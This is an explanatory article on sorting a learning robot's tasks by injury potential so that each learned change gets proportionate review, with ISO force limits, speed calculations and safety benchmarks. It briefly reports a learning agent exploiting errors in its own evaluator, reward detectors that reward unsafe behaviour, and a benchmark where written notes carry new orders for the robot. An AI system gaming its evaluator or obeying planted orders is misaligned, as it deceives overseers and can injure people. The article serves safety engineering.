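# Classifying robot tasks by injury potential to decide which learned changes need more scrutiny

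## Why learned changes to a robot need different amounts of review

Some robots keep learning on the job, and each round of learning can change how they move. On a busy site, these changes may come faster than people can review them closely. Classifying tasks by injury potential helps people decide how carefully to check each change. The method sorts the robot's tasks by the harm they could do to people or equipment, and gives each learned change the level of scrutiny required for the most dangerous task it can affect.

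A hypothetical mobile robot with two arms has five tasks, including folding towels and one that involves a blade. If it learns a neater fold overnight, a quick review may be enough. Few people would say the same of a new way of holding the blade. Deciding how much review is needed is difficult because a single round of training can produce both changes.

### What changes when a robot learns

The part of the robot that learns is its policy, the controller that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, lists the usual inputs as camera images, joint angles, force readings and sometimes an instruction in words. The policy outputs a motor command, or often a short sequence of commands at once. In most of the systems the survey covers, the policy is a neural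 network, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that training adjusts. Some of these networks handle many tasks, so the robot may use the same weights to fold a towel and to move a blade.

The simplest way to change a robot's policy after delivery is to fine-tune it on new data. Engineers record a person steering the robot through the task and train the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. If the gripper drifts into a position that no recording contains, the policy may not produce a good action, and small errors can grow into large ones. A person can fill some of these gaps by taking over when the robot errs, which adds training data for the situations in which the robot goes wrong.

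In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and receives a reward, for example 1 for a stable grasp and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. On a real robot, the reward comes from a person, a hand-written check or a learned success detector, and any error in that judgment passes into the policy. For example, if a detector counts a crushing grip as stable, the robot will learn to crush the objects it picks up.

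Other changes can alter what a robot does next time without changing its weights. The robot can store a recovery that once worked, keep a library of skills, or write small programs that combine its perception and control functions. The training program can also change. Language models can rewrite the code that computes the reward, and in *ENPIRE* (2026) Xiao and colleagues let coding agents revise the training infrastructure based on robot experiments. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that is learning to grasp. The robot changes what it can do when it updates its policy from failed attempts. It also changes how it will learn from then on if it revises how it selects or scores those attempts and keeps the revision.

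The term learned change covers any lasting change to a robot's weights, stored skills, reward, training code, or the routine that returns the scene to its starting state. If a robot tightens its grip halfway through an attempt and discards the adjustment afterwards, that is not a learned change. Han and colleagues call it task-local adaptation and place it at the bottom of a scale from L0 to L3, on which a lasting gain in ability is L1 and a lasting revision of the learning process is L2. The scale grades the evidence for self-improvement, not danger, so a modest L1 change to how the robot holds a blade may deserve more attention than an ambitious L2 change that affects only how it handles towels.

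Learning also does not reliably make a robot better, and a learning system's own scores are a poor substitute for an independent check. Luo and colleagues describe PlayWorld, a system that trains a policy inside a learned model of the physical world. Prolonged training could keep raising the reward predicted by the model while success on the real robot fell. They also cite a simulated study of automated skill discovery in which changes kept passing their tests over 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the target task, partly because the learning agent had begun to exploit errors in its own evaluator.

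Robot makers are already pursuing these methods, with varying success. On 20 August 2026, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree, told the World Robot Conference in Beijing that the company was developing a "self-evolving physical AI" system. According to China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026), AI models would search research papers, write robot-control code, test it in simulation and deploy it on physical machines. AI systems and human engineers would then evaluate the results and feed their assessments into the next cycle. By October the project was called Unitree Rehearsal, and Wang's stated aim was to automate as much of the cycle as possible, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026). Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides*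 described what Unitree had shown by then as closer to a proof of concept. In November, Wang conceded that automated self-improvement had moved more slowly in robotics than in large AI models, as reported in Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026).

Reimagine Robotics (2026), a company founded by former leaders of Google DeepMind's Applied Robotics team, makes robots that factory workers teach on site. A worker shows the robot the task, watches it try and corrects its mistakes. At one plastics business the robots tend 3D printers overnight, and the customer's staff later automated the washing, curing and drying stages. The company reports that, in a project to take apart used hard drives, the time to prototype and test a new behaviour fell from about one day to around ten minutes.

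### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), known to engineers as ISO 12100, is the basic international standard on assessing the risks of machines. It defines the terms for what a review should look for. Harm is physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Exposure means that a person is where the hazard can reach them, which the standard calls a hazardous situation. Risk is the combination of the harm's probability and severity.

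The blade in the invented robot's gripper is a hazard even when the robot works alone in a locked room, but nobody is exposed to it until a colleague walks up to the table. If the grip then slips, the slip is what ISO calls a hazardous event, and the cut is the harm. Towel folding has hazards too, because the arm can strike someone or pinch a finger, but the worst likely injury is much less severe. A learned change can shift either part of the risk. A faster swing makes a blow more severe, and a new route past a doorway makes one more likely.

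ISO also has designers assume that a hazard will eventually cause harm unless someone takes protective measures. A robot's clean safety record is therefore no reason to leave a hazard unprotected. The record is even weaker evidence for a robot that learns, because its policy may have changed since the record was collected.

In ISO 12100, a "task" is something people do on or near the machine, such as cleaning it, whereas this method classifies the robot's own tasks. Both kinds of task matter, because what people do near the robot determines how often they are exposed to hazards. The standard also leaves out damage to property, while this method counts harm to equipment. A draft revision of the standard, reproduced in part in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3 / DIS ballot initiated 20.07.2026* (2026), contains a note that the same process can be equally effective for risks to property.

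### Robot, task, component or change

A safety engineer sorting by risk first has to decide whether to sort robots, tasks, learned components or changes. Each can have its own risk class, and people easily mistake the class of one for the class of another.

Classifying the whole robot follows a long tradition. ISO has a tier of standards, type C, for the detailed safety requirements of a particular machine or group of machines. This suits a machine with one job. But the two-armed robot would get a single class, which would have to be strict enough for the blade, and every adjustment to the towel fold would fall under that class too.

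An engineer can instead look at what a learned component does inside the machine. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, puts self-evolving components that ensure safety functions in a separate category. A safety function serves to reduce a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A learned detector that stops a robot arm when a person approaches would fall into this category, but the policy that moves the arm might not, even though the arm is the part that could hit someone.

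The number of weights or lines of code a change alters is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to injury potential. Suppose the reward includes a penalty for letting an object slip. Raising that one number may change how the robot grips everything it handles, including the blade, whereas completely retraining a separate towel-folding skill could alter millions of weights without affecting the blade task.

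Injury potential is easiest to judge by task, because the task determines what the robot holds, how it has to move and who is likely to be nearby. This is why the classification applies to tasks. Reviewers then consider the component and the change to work out which tasks the learning could affect.

### Why equal review fails

Suppose a site requires a day of physical trials and a second engineer's approval for every learned change. At the ten minutes per behaviour that Reimagine Robotics reports, a robot could learn 48 new behaviours in an eight-hour shift, and checking them would take 48 days. Each trial also uses robot time and supervision and wears the hardware. Either nobody would teach the robot a better towel fold, or staff would begin to skip the review.

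Now suppose the site requires only ten supervised trials per change. A policy that drops what it holds once in every twenty attempts has about a 60 percent chance of completing ten trials without a drop. That hardly matters for towels, but it means the review will more often than not approve a policy that drops a blade once in every twenty uses. A compromise between the two rules would not help much, because it would still be slow for towels and miss too many faults for blades.

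Software companies often review changes lightly because they can restore the previous version if a release causes problems. Restoring a robot's previous software, known as rollback, can likewise stop a fault from recurring. But as Luo and colleagues point out, rollback does not repair an object that the robot has damaged. It does not heal an injured hand either. Even the restored policy may not behave as it did before, because objects have since moved, grippers have worn and sensor calibration has drifted.

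The timing of the harm also matters. Luo and colleagues identify two periods in which a self-modifying robot is dangerous. The first is during practice, when the robot explores, resets the scene and tries out behaviours that nobody has yet accepted. The second is after acceptance, when the revised robot may enter situations that its monitors and recovery routines were not designed to handle. Problems in one period can lead to problems in the other. In their example, a robot crushes an object while exploring, a revised reset routine leaves the object out of the gripper's reach, and a detector that misses the damage keeps the episode as useful experience. A review held only on the day of release would come too late to prevent the robot from crushing the object, so for a task with a blade, someone has to decide how the robot may practise before it starts.

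### The procedure in outline

Engineers first describe each task in enough detail to reveal its hazards. They estimate what injury contact could cause and classify the task by the worst credible harm and its likelihood. They then set limits on speed, force, space or tools that the learning system cannot change. For each learned change, they identify which tasks and safeguards it can affect. The most dangerous of those tasks determines the review level, which is how much checking the change must pass before the robot may use it and how independent that checking must be. They also find out whether the law requires outside approval, and they test the changed policy before and after release.

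No single standard prescribes this whole process. The early steps follow the order in an ISO standard, in which the designer determines the limits of the machine, identifies its hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and then reduces them. That standard is under revision, and the draft that went to ballot on 20 July 2026 adds a reference to the self-evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence and a new subclause on remote software updates. Other steps are based on law or experiments. The rule that joins the steps is that each change receives the review required for the most dangerous task it affects. This rule was built from these parts, and following it does not by itself show that a manufacturer conforms to any standard.

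## Describing a task so that its hazards show

A task needs a written description before anyone can classify it, because its name leaves out much of what makes it dangerous. "Hand over the cup" might mean giving cold water to an adult or hot tea to a small child, and the robot's arm could move the same way in both cases.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2024), the final draft of the current standard for industrial robot applications, compares a robot carrying a small, hot metal bolt with one carrying a large box of paper tissues. The bolt is the more harmful load. This part of the standard covers the whole application, including the robot, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can develop and test only an application as collaborative, not a robot by itself.

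The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) warns in its technical manual that a robot that can lift only 3 kg may still do very dangerous work. It also calls for separate risk assessments of robots that look identical, since one may stand next to a wall, where its arm can trap someone, and the other next to a walkway, where more people come within reach.

### Five tasks for one robot

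The invented two-armed mobile robot has these tasks:

- **A:** folding towels with nobody in reach
- **B:** handing a cup to a seated person
- **C:** lifting a 10 kg crate from a shelf to a cart, with the base parked, while people pass
- **D:** cutting packing straps with a blade beside a worker
- **E:** loading a costly milling machine with nobody present

Even these short phrases contain information that a task's name would omit. "Lifting a crate" would leave out the people walking past, and "loading a machine" would leave out that a mistake could be expensive even if nobody gets hurt. But the phrases are still too short. The one for Task A includes no reason for assuming that nobody is in reach. The assumption is fairly safe if a locked door keeps people out, but if the robot folds towels at night because the room is usually empty then, a cleaner could walk in.

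### What to write down

European law already makes manufacturers do something similar for whole machines. *Essential health and safety requirements*, an annex to the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive, requires them to determine a machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to identify its hazards. Such misuse is use that the instructions do not intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour" (EU Monitor, *Annexes to COM(2021)202*, 2021).

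In the draft revision of its basic standard on machine risk, ISO divides a machine's limits into use, space, time and other limits. According to a summary by IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, space limits include how far the moving parts can travel, and time limits include how long a cutting edge lasts. The time limit matters for task D because a blunt blade needs more force and may slip.

Eight entries cover most of this for a robot task: motion, tool, load, objects, people within reach, nearby equipment, foreseeable misuse and the state left behind. No standard prescribes this form. Here is a full description of task C.

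| Entry | Task C: lifting a crate from shelf to cart |
|---|---|
| Motion | Both arms pull the crate off the shelf, carry it across and lower it onto the cart. The base stays parked. The robot may use any path and speed that its fixed limits allow. |
| Tool | Two grippers. No blade or powered tool. |
| Load | One crate, 10 kg with its contents, which may slide about inside. No hot items, open liquids or hazardous chemicals. |
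| Objects | The shelf, the cart and the other crates, one of which may lean on the crate the robot takes. |
| People within reach | Adult staff walk past during the lift. They may stop, crouch by the cart or put a hand on the crate. |
| Nearby equipment | The cart can roll if its brake is off. The shelf can tip if the robot pulls on it. |
| Foreseeable misuse | Someone overfills the crate, forgets the brake, helps to steady the load or ducks under the raised arms. |
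| State left behind | The crate sits flat and fully on the cart. The cart is still, the remaining crates are stable and the grippers are empty. |

The motion entry is deliberately broad because the robot keeps learning. Even if its present policy always carries the crate close to the floor, the next round of training may produce a higher path, so engineers can rule out a fall from shoulder height only if a fixed limit keeps the crate low. A proposal for the EU Machinery Regulation, available on the parliamentary exchange IPEX, would similarly require manufacturers to identify hazards that they can foresee from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour.

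Someone describing a task from an office is more likely to get the misuse entry wrong than any other. OSHA recommends that a team including knowledgeable employees list the tasks and the hazards of each. The people who move crates every day are likely to know that some workers forget the brake.

### Hazards that force and speed miss

Engineers can measure how hard a robot arm hits or squeezes someone and compare the result with contact force limits. But this comparison is little help in identifying some of the worst possible injuries in the five tasks. In task C, the crate could break someone's foot without the arm touching anyone. In task B, the robot could hand someone tea hot enough to scald them, even if it moved slowly and gently.

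OSHA's list of robot hazards includes parts that fly out of a failed gripper, hot surfaces, chemical fumes, electric shock, and spills on which people slip. Some of these depend on what the robot is holding, and others on where it puts things. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) records each hazard of the second kind compactly, as a pair of objects, a description, and a spatial relation to avoid. For instance, a cup of water and a laptop would have the relation "avoid above", because the water might spill. For task E, an engineer could list the workpiece and the milling machine's spindle with "avoid collision".

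Some tasks remain unsafe even if the robot takes a safer path. Of the 23 test tasks in *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), eight have no hazards, ten are hazardous but can be done safely with precautions, and five are inherently unsafe. If a description shows that a task is inherently unsafe, the robot should not do it, so there is no need to classify it.

Other harm comes after the robot has finished. Folding towels can be dangerous if the robot leaves the pile on a heater. A crate that overhangs a cart may fall when someone later pushes the cart. The entry for the state left behind is meant to catch such cases. Two recent sets of experiments suggest that robots often get this part of the job wrong.

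### Finishing the job safely

In *SAFESTAGE* (2026), Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested whether robots that complete a task also complete it safely. They built 97 simulated tasks. In 27, the hazard exists at the start, such as a bottle resting on the coffee can that the robot has to move. In 40, it arises during the task, such as when the robot carries a dumbbell too close to a pair of glasses. In the other 30, the robot leaves a hazard behind, such as a bottle too near the edge of a shelf. The simulation continues for five seconds after the robot reaches its goal to detect objects that slide or fall late.

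Four trained policies controlled a simulated Franka Panda arm, and each attempted every task 30 times under each type of instruction. With ordinary instructions, they reached the goal in 34 percent of runs but did so safely in only 10 percent. The policies did worst on hazards that were present at the start. In 92 percent of runs with such hazards, the robot moved the object before making it safe to do so. The leaning crate in task C poses the same problem.

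Luo, Zhang and colleagues designed every task to include at least one direct but unsafe way of reaching the goal, and their simulation does not fully reproduce sensor noise or damage to materials, so the 71 percent figure is not an estimate for everyday work. But the result points to a risk for robots that learn from rewards. Like the detector that accepts a crushing grip, a detector that checks only whether the coffee can has reached the plate would reward a run in which the bottle fell over.

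Adding a general safety reminder to the robots' instructions made almost no difference. When the instructions described the specific danger and the precaution it required, safe completions fell to 6 percent, largely because the robots completed fewer tasks. A good task description can help an engineer choose safeguards, but giving it to the robot may not prevent injuries.

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied another type of controller, in which general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, plan a robot's actions from camera images. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 tasks for a simulated Panda arm and 13 for a physical Dobot CR5V2 arm, which handled harmless props such as silicone knives near a mannequin.

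Some of the instructions are dangerous in themselves, like putting a phone into water. Others require a safer plan, such as carrying a cup around a laptop instead of over it. In other tasks, a hand or a pet suddenly appears in the container, or a written note contains new orders for the robot. In the last group, the robot has to remember something. For example, it moves a pan that has just been heated, and then a person asks it to put the pan in their hands.

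Without extra safeguards, the models did harm in 9 to 61 percent of simulated runs, depending on the model, and in 15 to 77 percent of physical runs. Harm here includes dangerous situations that had not yet caused damage, such as a knife passing over a hand. The leading models did worst when they had to find a safer plan. GPT-6 Astra did harm in 32 percent of those simulated runs, compared with 11 percent overall.

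Zhu and colleagues propose a safeguard called LEASH, which gives the model 13 written safety rules. One is that a surface may still be hot even if it no longer steams or glows. A separate, faster model checks the instruction and each proposed action, then checks again just before the robot opens its gripper or pours. With LEASH, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs. Weaker models improved too, but xAI's Grok 4.7 still caused harm in 5 of its 13 physical runs.

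The other four models tested on the physical arm caused no recorded harm with LEASH, but 13 runs each are too few to rule out occasional harm. The models also avoided some harm by not doing the tasks. None of the four completed either of the physical tasks most like task D, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a knife. The results are therefore little evidence that a robot can safely use a blade beside a worker.

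The improvement with LEASH also does not show that written rules work well by themselves. Zhu and colleagues did not run a full comparison with each part removed in turn, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from that of the checks, which can block an action.

### Turning hazards into conditions

A task safety contract is a more formal way to connect a description to the robot's behaviour. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, propose contracts with three parts. Invariants must stay true throughout the task. Guards must be true before a particular action. Abort conditions make the robot stop immediately. A contract for task B might have these conditions:

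- **Invariant:** the cup stays upright.
- **Guard:** before the gripper opens, the seated person has a firm hold on the cup.
- **Abort condition:** a child comes within reach.

The contract C = (I, G, A) consists of invariants, guards and abort conditions. A plan with actions a₁ to a_L takes the scene through states s₀ to s_L. The plan passes if every invariant is true in every state, every guard is true in the state just before the action it protects, and no abort condition is ever true. Software checks the plan before the robot moves, and a monitor repeats the checks during the task. If the monitor stops the robot, it rejects any further actions.

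The SafeGate system has a language model examine a command for hazards at three levels. In "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", an example from Obi and colleagues, the first level covers only the action and the object, and the hot coffee is already a hazard. The second level adds the surroundings, such as toys on the floor. The third adds the person. The command doesn't give the daughter's age, so the model has to flag it as unknown instead of assuming that she is an adult. At every level, the model checks for physical and psychological harm, demands beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous consequences later on.

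SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template people wrote in advance and fills in the objects from the command. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, and it requests any critical fact that is missing. If no template covers a hazard, SafeGate blocks the robot until someone writes one.

Obi and colleagues tested the system on 230 commands. It accepted 93 percent of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones, while two earlier constraint-based systems accepted 26 and 39 percent of the unsafe commands. OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, used alone, also accepted no unsafe commands, but it accepted only 52 percent of the safe ones.

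SafeGate looks weaker on ambiguous commands, asking for clarification on only 28 percent of them, compared with 91 percent for GPT-4o. Obi and colleagues see this partly as a strength, since the system can resolve some ambiguities by reasoning. That may be fine for towels, but with a blade or a hot drink, an unnecessary question usually does much less harm than a wrong guess. They tested the system on a physical robot only qualitatively, so there are no failure rates for the contracts in real use.

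### When the list of hazards is incomplete

Templates and descriptions both depend on someone having thought of the hazard. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, argue that this becomes unworkable for robots that can attempt almost any task. Traditional robot safety defines physical states to avoid, such as an arm being too close to a person. But whether it is safe to give someone blueberries depends on whether the person is a baby and whether the blueberries are whole, which position and speed do not show.

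People also leave a lot unsaid. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it to know not to mix bleach with ammonia. Sinha and colleagues think it is infeasible to list all such constraints. Even for industrial robots, ISO considers the applications too varied for a list of all significant hazards. Sinha and colleagues add that the more a hazard depends on meaning, the later the harm tends to appear, which makes it harder to trace back to what the robot did.

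A site can stop the robot from attempting almost any task by permitting only the five tasks it has described and putting everything else in the strictest class until someone writes a description. The same rule applies when a familiar task changes. If a child sits down in the chair, the robot is no longer doing task B, even though the instruction and the movement are the same. SafeGate handles hazards that have no template in a similar way.

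This makes the list of hazards much shorter, but the list is still incomplete. Someone might leave a leaking bottle of bleach among the towels, and the robot may not notice. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that serves spoiled milk because it has no sense of smell. The strictest class helps only if a person or the robot recognises that something is new.

The restriction also makes robots less useful. People want general-purpose robots to handle requests that nobody planned for, and Sinha and colleagues warn that robots that ask for help too often can overwhelm their operators. The restriction is probably acceptable in a warehouse with five stable tasks. In a home, where new objects and requests appear every day, the strictest class might soon contain most of what the owner wants done. A household robot would need a much broader set of descriptions, or its owner would have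 to accept frequent refusals.

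## Estimating injury from contact: force, pressure, mass and speed

After working out which parts of the robot or its load might touch someone during a task, engineers have to estimate how badly that contact could hurt. A short calculation from the robot's mass and speed gives a usable estimate for a blunt blow but is nearly useless for a blade. For blunt blows, it also gives the speed at which the arm becomes too dangerous. This limit matters for a robot that learns, because moving faster is one of the easiest ways for a policy to finish a task sooner.

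### Blows and clamping

In a transient contact, the robot hits a body part that is then free to move away, as when a robot arm bumps a passer-by's shoulder. In a quasi-static contact, the robot clamps or presses a body part that cannot move away, such as a hand caught between a crate and a shelf.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of safety limits for robots that touch people, describes a typical collision as a brief impact followed by sustained pressure. ISO counts a contact as transient only if it lasts less than half a second. If the crate pins someone against the cart, the force may reach the transient limit at first, but within half a second it has to fall to the limit for clamping, which is half as high for most of the body.

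Clamping has the lower limit because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one. A struck shoulder also gives way, so the force soon drops, whereas a motor can keep pressing on a clamped hand for as long as it has power. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, therefore requires a way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes. Under the guide, designers may leave a risk of clamping only where they cannot fully prevent it, and only for the arms and hands.

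### Limits for each part of the body

ISO's 2011 robot standards did not cover people and robots working in contact. In 2016, ISO set limits on force, pressure and speed for such work in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). DGUV's guide contains the same force and pressure limits, for 29 points on the body in 12 regions. The force limits are in newtons (N), and ten newtons is roughly the weight of one kilogram.

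| Body region | Force when clamped (N) | Force in a blow (N) | Peak pressure when clamped (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | none set | 110–130 |
| Face | 65 | none set | 110 |
| Neck | 150 | 300 | 140–210 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 | 160–210 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 120–170 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 140 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 360 | 210 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 300 | 190–220 |
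| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 320 | 180–190 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190–300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | 220–250 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 260 | 210–220 |

The pressure limits also double for a blow, except on the skull, forehead and face.

A contact has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. The force limit matters for a wide, padded surface, which produces little pressure but can still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over. For a corner, pressure matters more. According to Behrens and Pliske (2019) in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, the largest acceptable force is the force limit or the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, whichever is smaller. On the breastbone, where the clamping limits are 140 N and 120 N/cm², the pressure limit is therefore the stricter one for contact areas below about 1.2 cm², roughly the size of a fingertip.

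In 2025 ISO moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications, without changing the limits. According to Zanella and colleagues, the methods for both kinds of contact are unchanged in Annex M of the new edition, and engineers can use the two documents interchangeably for this purpose. ISO labels the annex informative, so it is guidance, not a requirement in itself. The standard as a whole gained legal weight in September 2026, when the EU listed it as a harmonised standard under the Machinery Directive, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

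### Pain or injury

DGUV's research institute reviewed 180 publications and chose force limits meant to keep any injury below grade 1, the grade for minor injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The doubling for blows also comes from earlier publications. The pressure limits come from an experiment and mark the onset of pain.

Researchers at the University of Mainz completed that experiment in 2014. They tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, a machine pressed a plunger 14 mm square, with rounded edges, against each of the 29 points. The force rose by 2 to 5 N per second, and the subject pushed a button as soon as the pressure became painful.

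In DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, pain thresholds varied widely between people and between body parts. Half of the subjects felt pain by 15 N at the chewing muscle and by 58 N at the pad of the index finger. On the finger, the most sensitive tenth felt pain by 35 N and the least sensitive tenth only above 102 N. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference. The researchers saw only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, so pain from a slow, rounded plunger seems to begin well before injury.

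ISO's pressure limits are less cautious than the words "onset of pain" suggest. Each limit is the third quartile of the pain thresholds from Mainz, so three quarters of the subjects had felt pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. The limits are also less reliable for some parts of the body. In *Pressure pain thresholds*, Geissler, Letzel and colleagues advise caution with the breastbone, forehead, abdomen and spine, because the peak pressure at which the same person felt pain varied more there.

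### From force to speed

To apply a force limit, someone setting up a robot needs to know how fast the arm can move without exceeding it. Zanella and colleagues derive this speed by modelling the collision as two masses, the robot and the body part, with a spring between them representing the soft tissue.

Only part of the arm's mass contributes to the blow, since the parts near the base barely move. ISO's simple estimate of the robot's effective mass, mᵣ, is half the mass M of all the moving parts plus the whole load L, including the gripper:

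mᵣ = M/2 + L

The robot, of mass mᵣ, hits a stationary body part of mass mₕ at speed v. The tissue compresses as the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed, which is mᵣv/(mᵣ + mₕ) because momentum is conserved. At that moment, the compression and force are greatest.

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it, and the difference has gone into the tissue. Subtracting one from the other gives ½μv², where μ is the combined mass:

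μ = 1/(1/mₕ + 1/mᵣ)

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores the energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force, and rearranging gives the highest speed for a given force limit:

F = v√(μk), so v = F/√(μk)

The force is therefore proportional to speed but only to the square root of the combined mass, μ. If a robot learns to move twice as fast, the force doubles. A heavier load has less effect, both because of the square root and because μ can never exceed the mass of the body part.

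### The cup and the crate

Suppose each arm of the invented robot has 20 kg of moving parts. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives approximately the same figure for the KUKA iiwa, a lightweight industrial arm. In task B, the gripper, cup and drink together weigh 2 kg. In task C, the load is the 10 kg crate.

The likely point of contact is the chest, which has a limit of 280 N for a blow and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. The example assumes an effective mass of 40 kg for the chest because a blow there moves much of the upper body. Assuming 30 kg instead would raise the speed limit for task B only from 0.58 to 0.60 m/s.

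| | Task B (cup) | Task C (crate) |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 2 kg | 10 kg |
| Effective mass of the robot | 12 kg | 20 kg |
| Combined mass μ | 9.2 kg | 13.3 kg |
| Highest speed for 280 N | 0.58 m/s | 0.49 m/s |
| Peak force at 0.5 m/s | 240 N | 289 N |

At 0.5 m/s, roughly a third of normal walking pace, the cup stays within the limit and the crate just exceeds it. The crate is five times as heavy as the cup but hits only 20 percent harder.

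If the robot learns to hand over the cup at 0.8 m/s, the peak force rises to about 384 N, 37 percent above the limit. The cup still arrives upright and on time, so a success detector would score the change as an improvement.

The result for task C is probably too lenient, because it counts only one arm and the robot lifts the crate with both. When the moving parts of both arms are included, the effective mass is 30 kg, the speed limit falls to 0.43 m/s and the force at 0.5 m/s rises to about 327 N. Task C fails at 0.5 m/s in both calculations.

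Clamping lowers the speed limit further. If a person stands with their back against the shelf, their chest cannot move away, so the combined mass equals the robot's full effective mass. Even with only one arm in the calculation, the first force peak then reaches 280 N at about 0.40 m/s for the crate. The robot must also reduce the force to 140 N within half a second, which it can do only by stopping or backing off.

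Padding is one way to recover some speed. A pad as stiff as the chest would halve the overall stiffness and cut the peak force by 29 percent, to about 204 N for the crate at 0.5 m/s. The pad reduces the force this way only until it is fully compressed, and the crate needs padding as well as the arm.

### How cautious the calculation is

Many engineers consider ISO's method too strict. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) and *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) criticise the rule of counting half the moving mass. This rule usually overestimates the effective mass and so makes the robot slower than it needs to be.

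The second of these papers also objects that the method treats the collision as fully inelastic, as if robot and body stayed together after the blow. This objection seems weaker, because in the spring model the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, and whether the two bounce apart afterwards doesn't change that peak.

An arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the blow. An arm striking sideways with its hand can have a much lower effective mass than the same arm thrusting forward in line with its joints. A learned policy may therefore change the effective mass by adopting a new posture, even if the arm moves no faster. The half-mass rule would give the same estimate for both postures. That estimate is usually high, so the error will often be harmless, but an engineer who replaces the rule with a more exact, lower mass has to recalculate it for every posture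 the policy might learn.

The calculation can also be far too lenient if v includes only the robot's speed, because v is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other. People walk past in task C, and if someone walking at 1 m/s meets a crate moving towards them at 0.5 m/s, v is 1.5 m/s and the formula gives about 870 N, three times the limit. Zanella and colleagues raise an extreme version of this problem when they ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" if a person runs into it while it is standing still. Limiting the arm's speed cannot solve this problem, but a layout that keeps the walkway out of the crate's path can.

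Early robot designs stopped the arm when changes in motor current revealed a contact. Such a stop comes too late to reduce the first peak in force by much, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). It can still shorten the time a person is clamped, but the force of the blow depends largely on the arm's speed before contact.

For these reasons, DGUV tells integrators to measure the forces if they have no experience with the contact in question. Integrators let the robot hit or squeeze a fixed device that uses springs and rubber to simulate the body part. DGUV also lists program changes among the events that can alter contact forces and require a new inspection. A learning robot could therefore need a new inspection after every round of training.

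### Volunteers and a pendulum

Behrens and Pliske's team struck volunteers with a pendulum between 2015 and 2019. The team fixed each body part in place and gave the subjects sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they couldn't brace for the blow. The pendulum weighed about 6 or 16 kg and reached up to 1.25 m/s. The team raised the speed slightly after each blow until the subject felt slight pain and said "stop".

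The pain thresholds measured on the chest were all below ISO's limit of 280 N. With a blunt foam impactor, three quarters of the subjects had felt pain by about 110 N on the breastbone and 120 N on the chest muscle. The highest recorded threshold for either spot was about 240 N. Task B produces that force at 0.5 m/s, so the blow would probably hurt nearly everyone despite being about 40 N below the ISO limit. To stay at 110 N, the arm would have to slow to about 0.23 m/s with the cup and 0.19 m/s with the crate.

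This does not prove the ISO limit wrong, because the limit is meant to prevent injury and the volunteers stopped at slight pain. An engineer has to decide whether to estimate pain or injury. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* allows either the onset of pain or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a small bruise, depending on the risk of a collision. For a contact that happens every day, pain seems the better choice, because few people would accept a robot that hurts them once a shift.

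Doubling the limits for blows also fits some body parts better than others. Behrens and Pliske found that people tolerated 2.8 times as much force from a blunt blow as from blunt clamping at the end joint of the forefinger, but only 1.2 times as much at the breastbone. For most points on the hand, ISO's 280 N limit is stricter than the Fraunhofer results would require.

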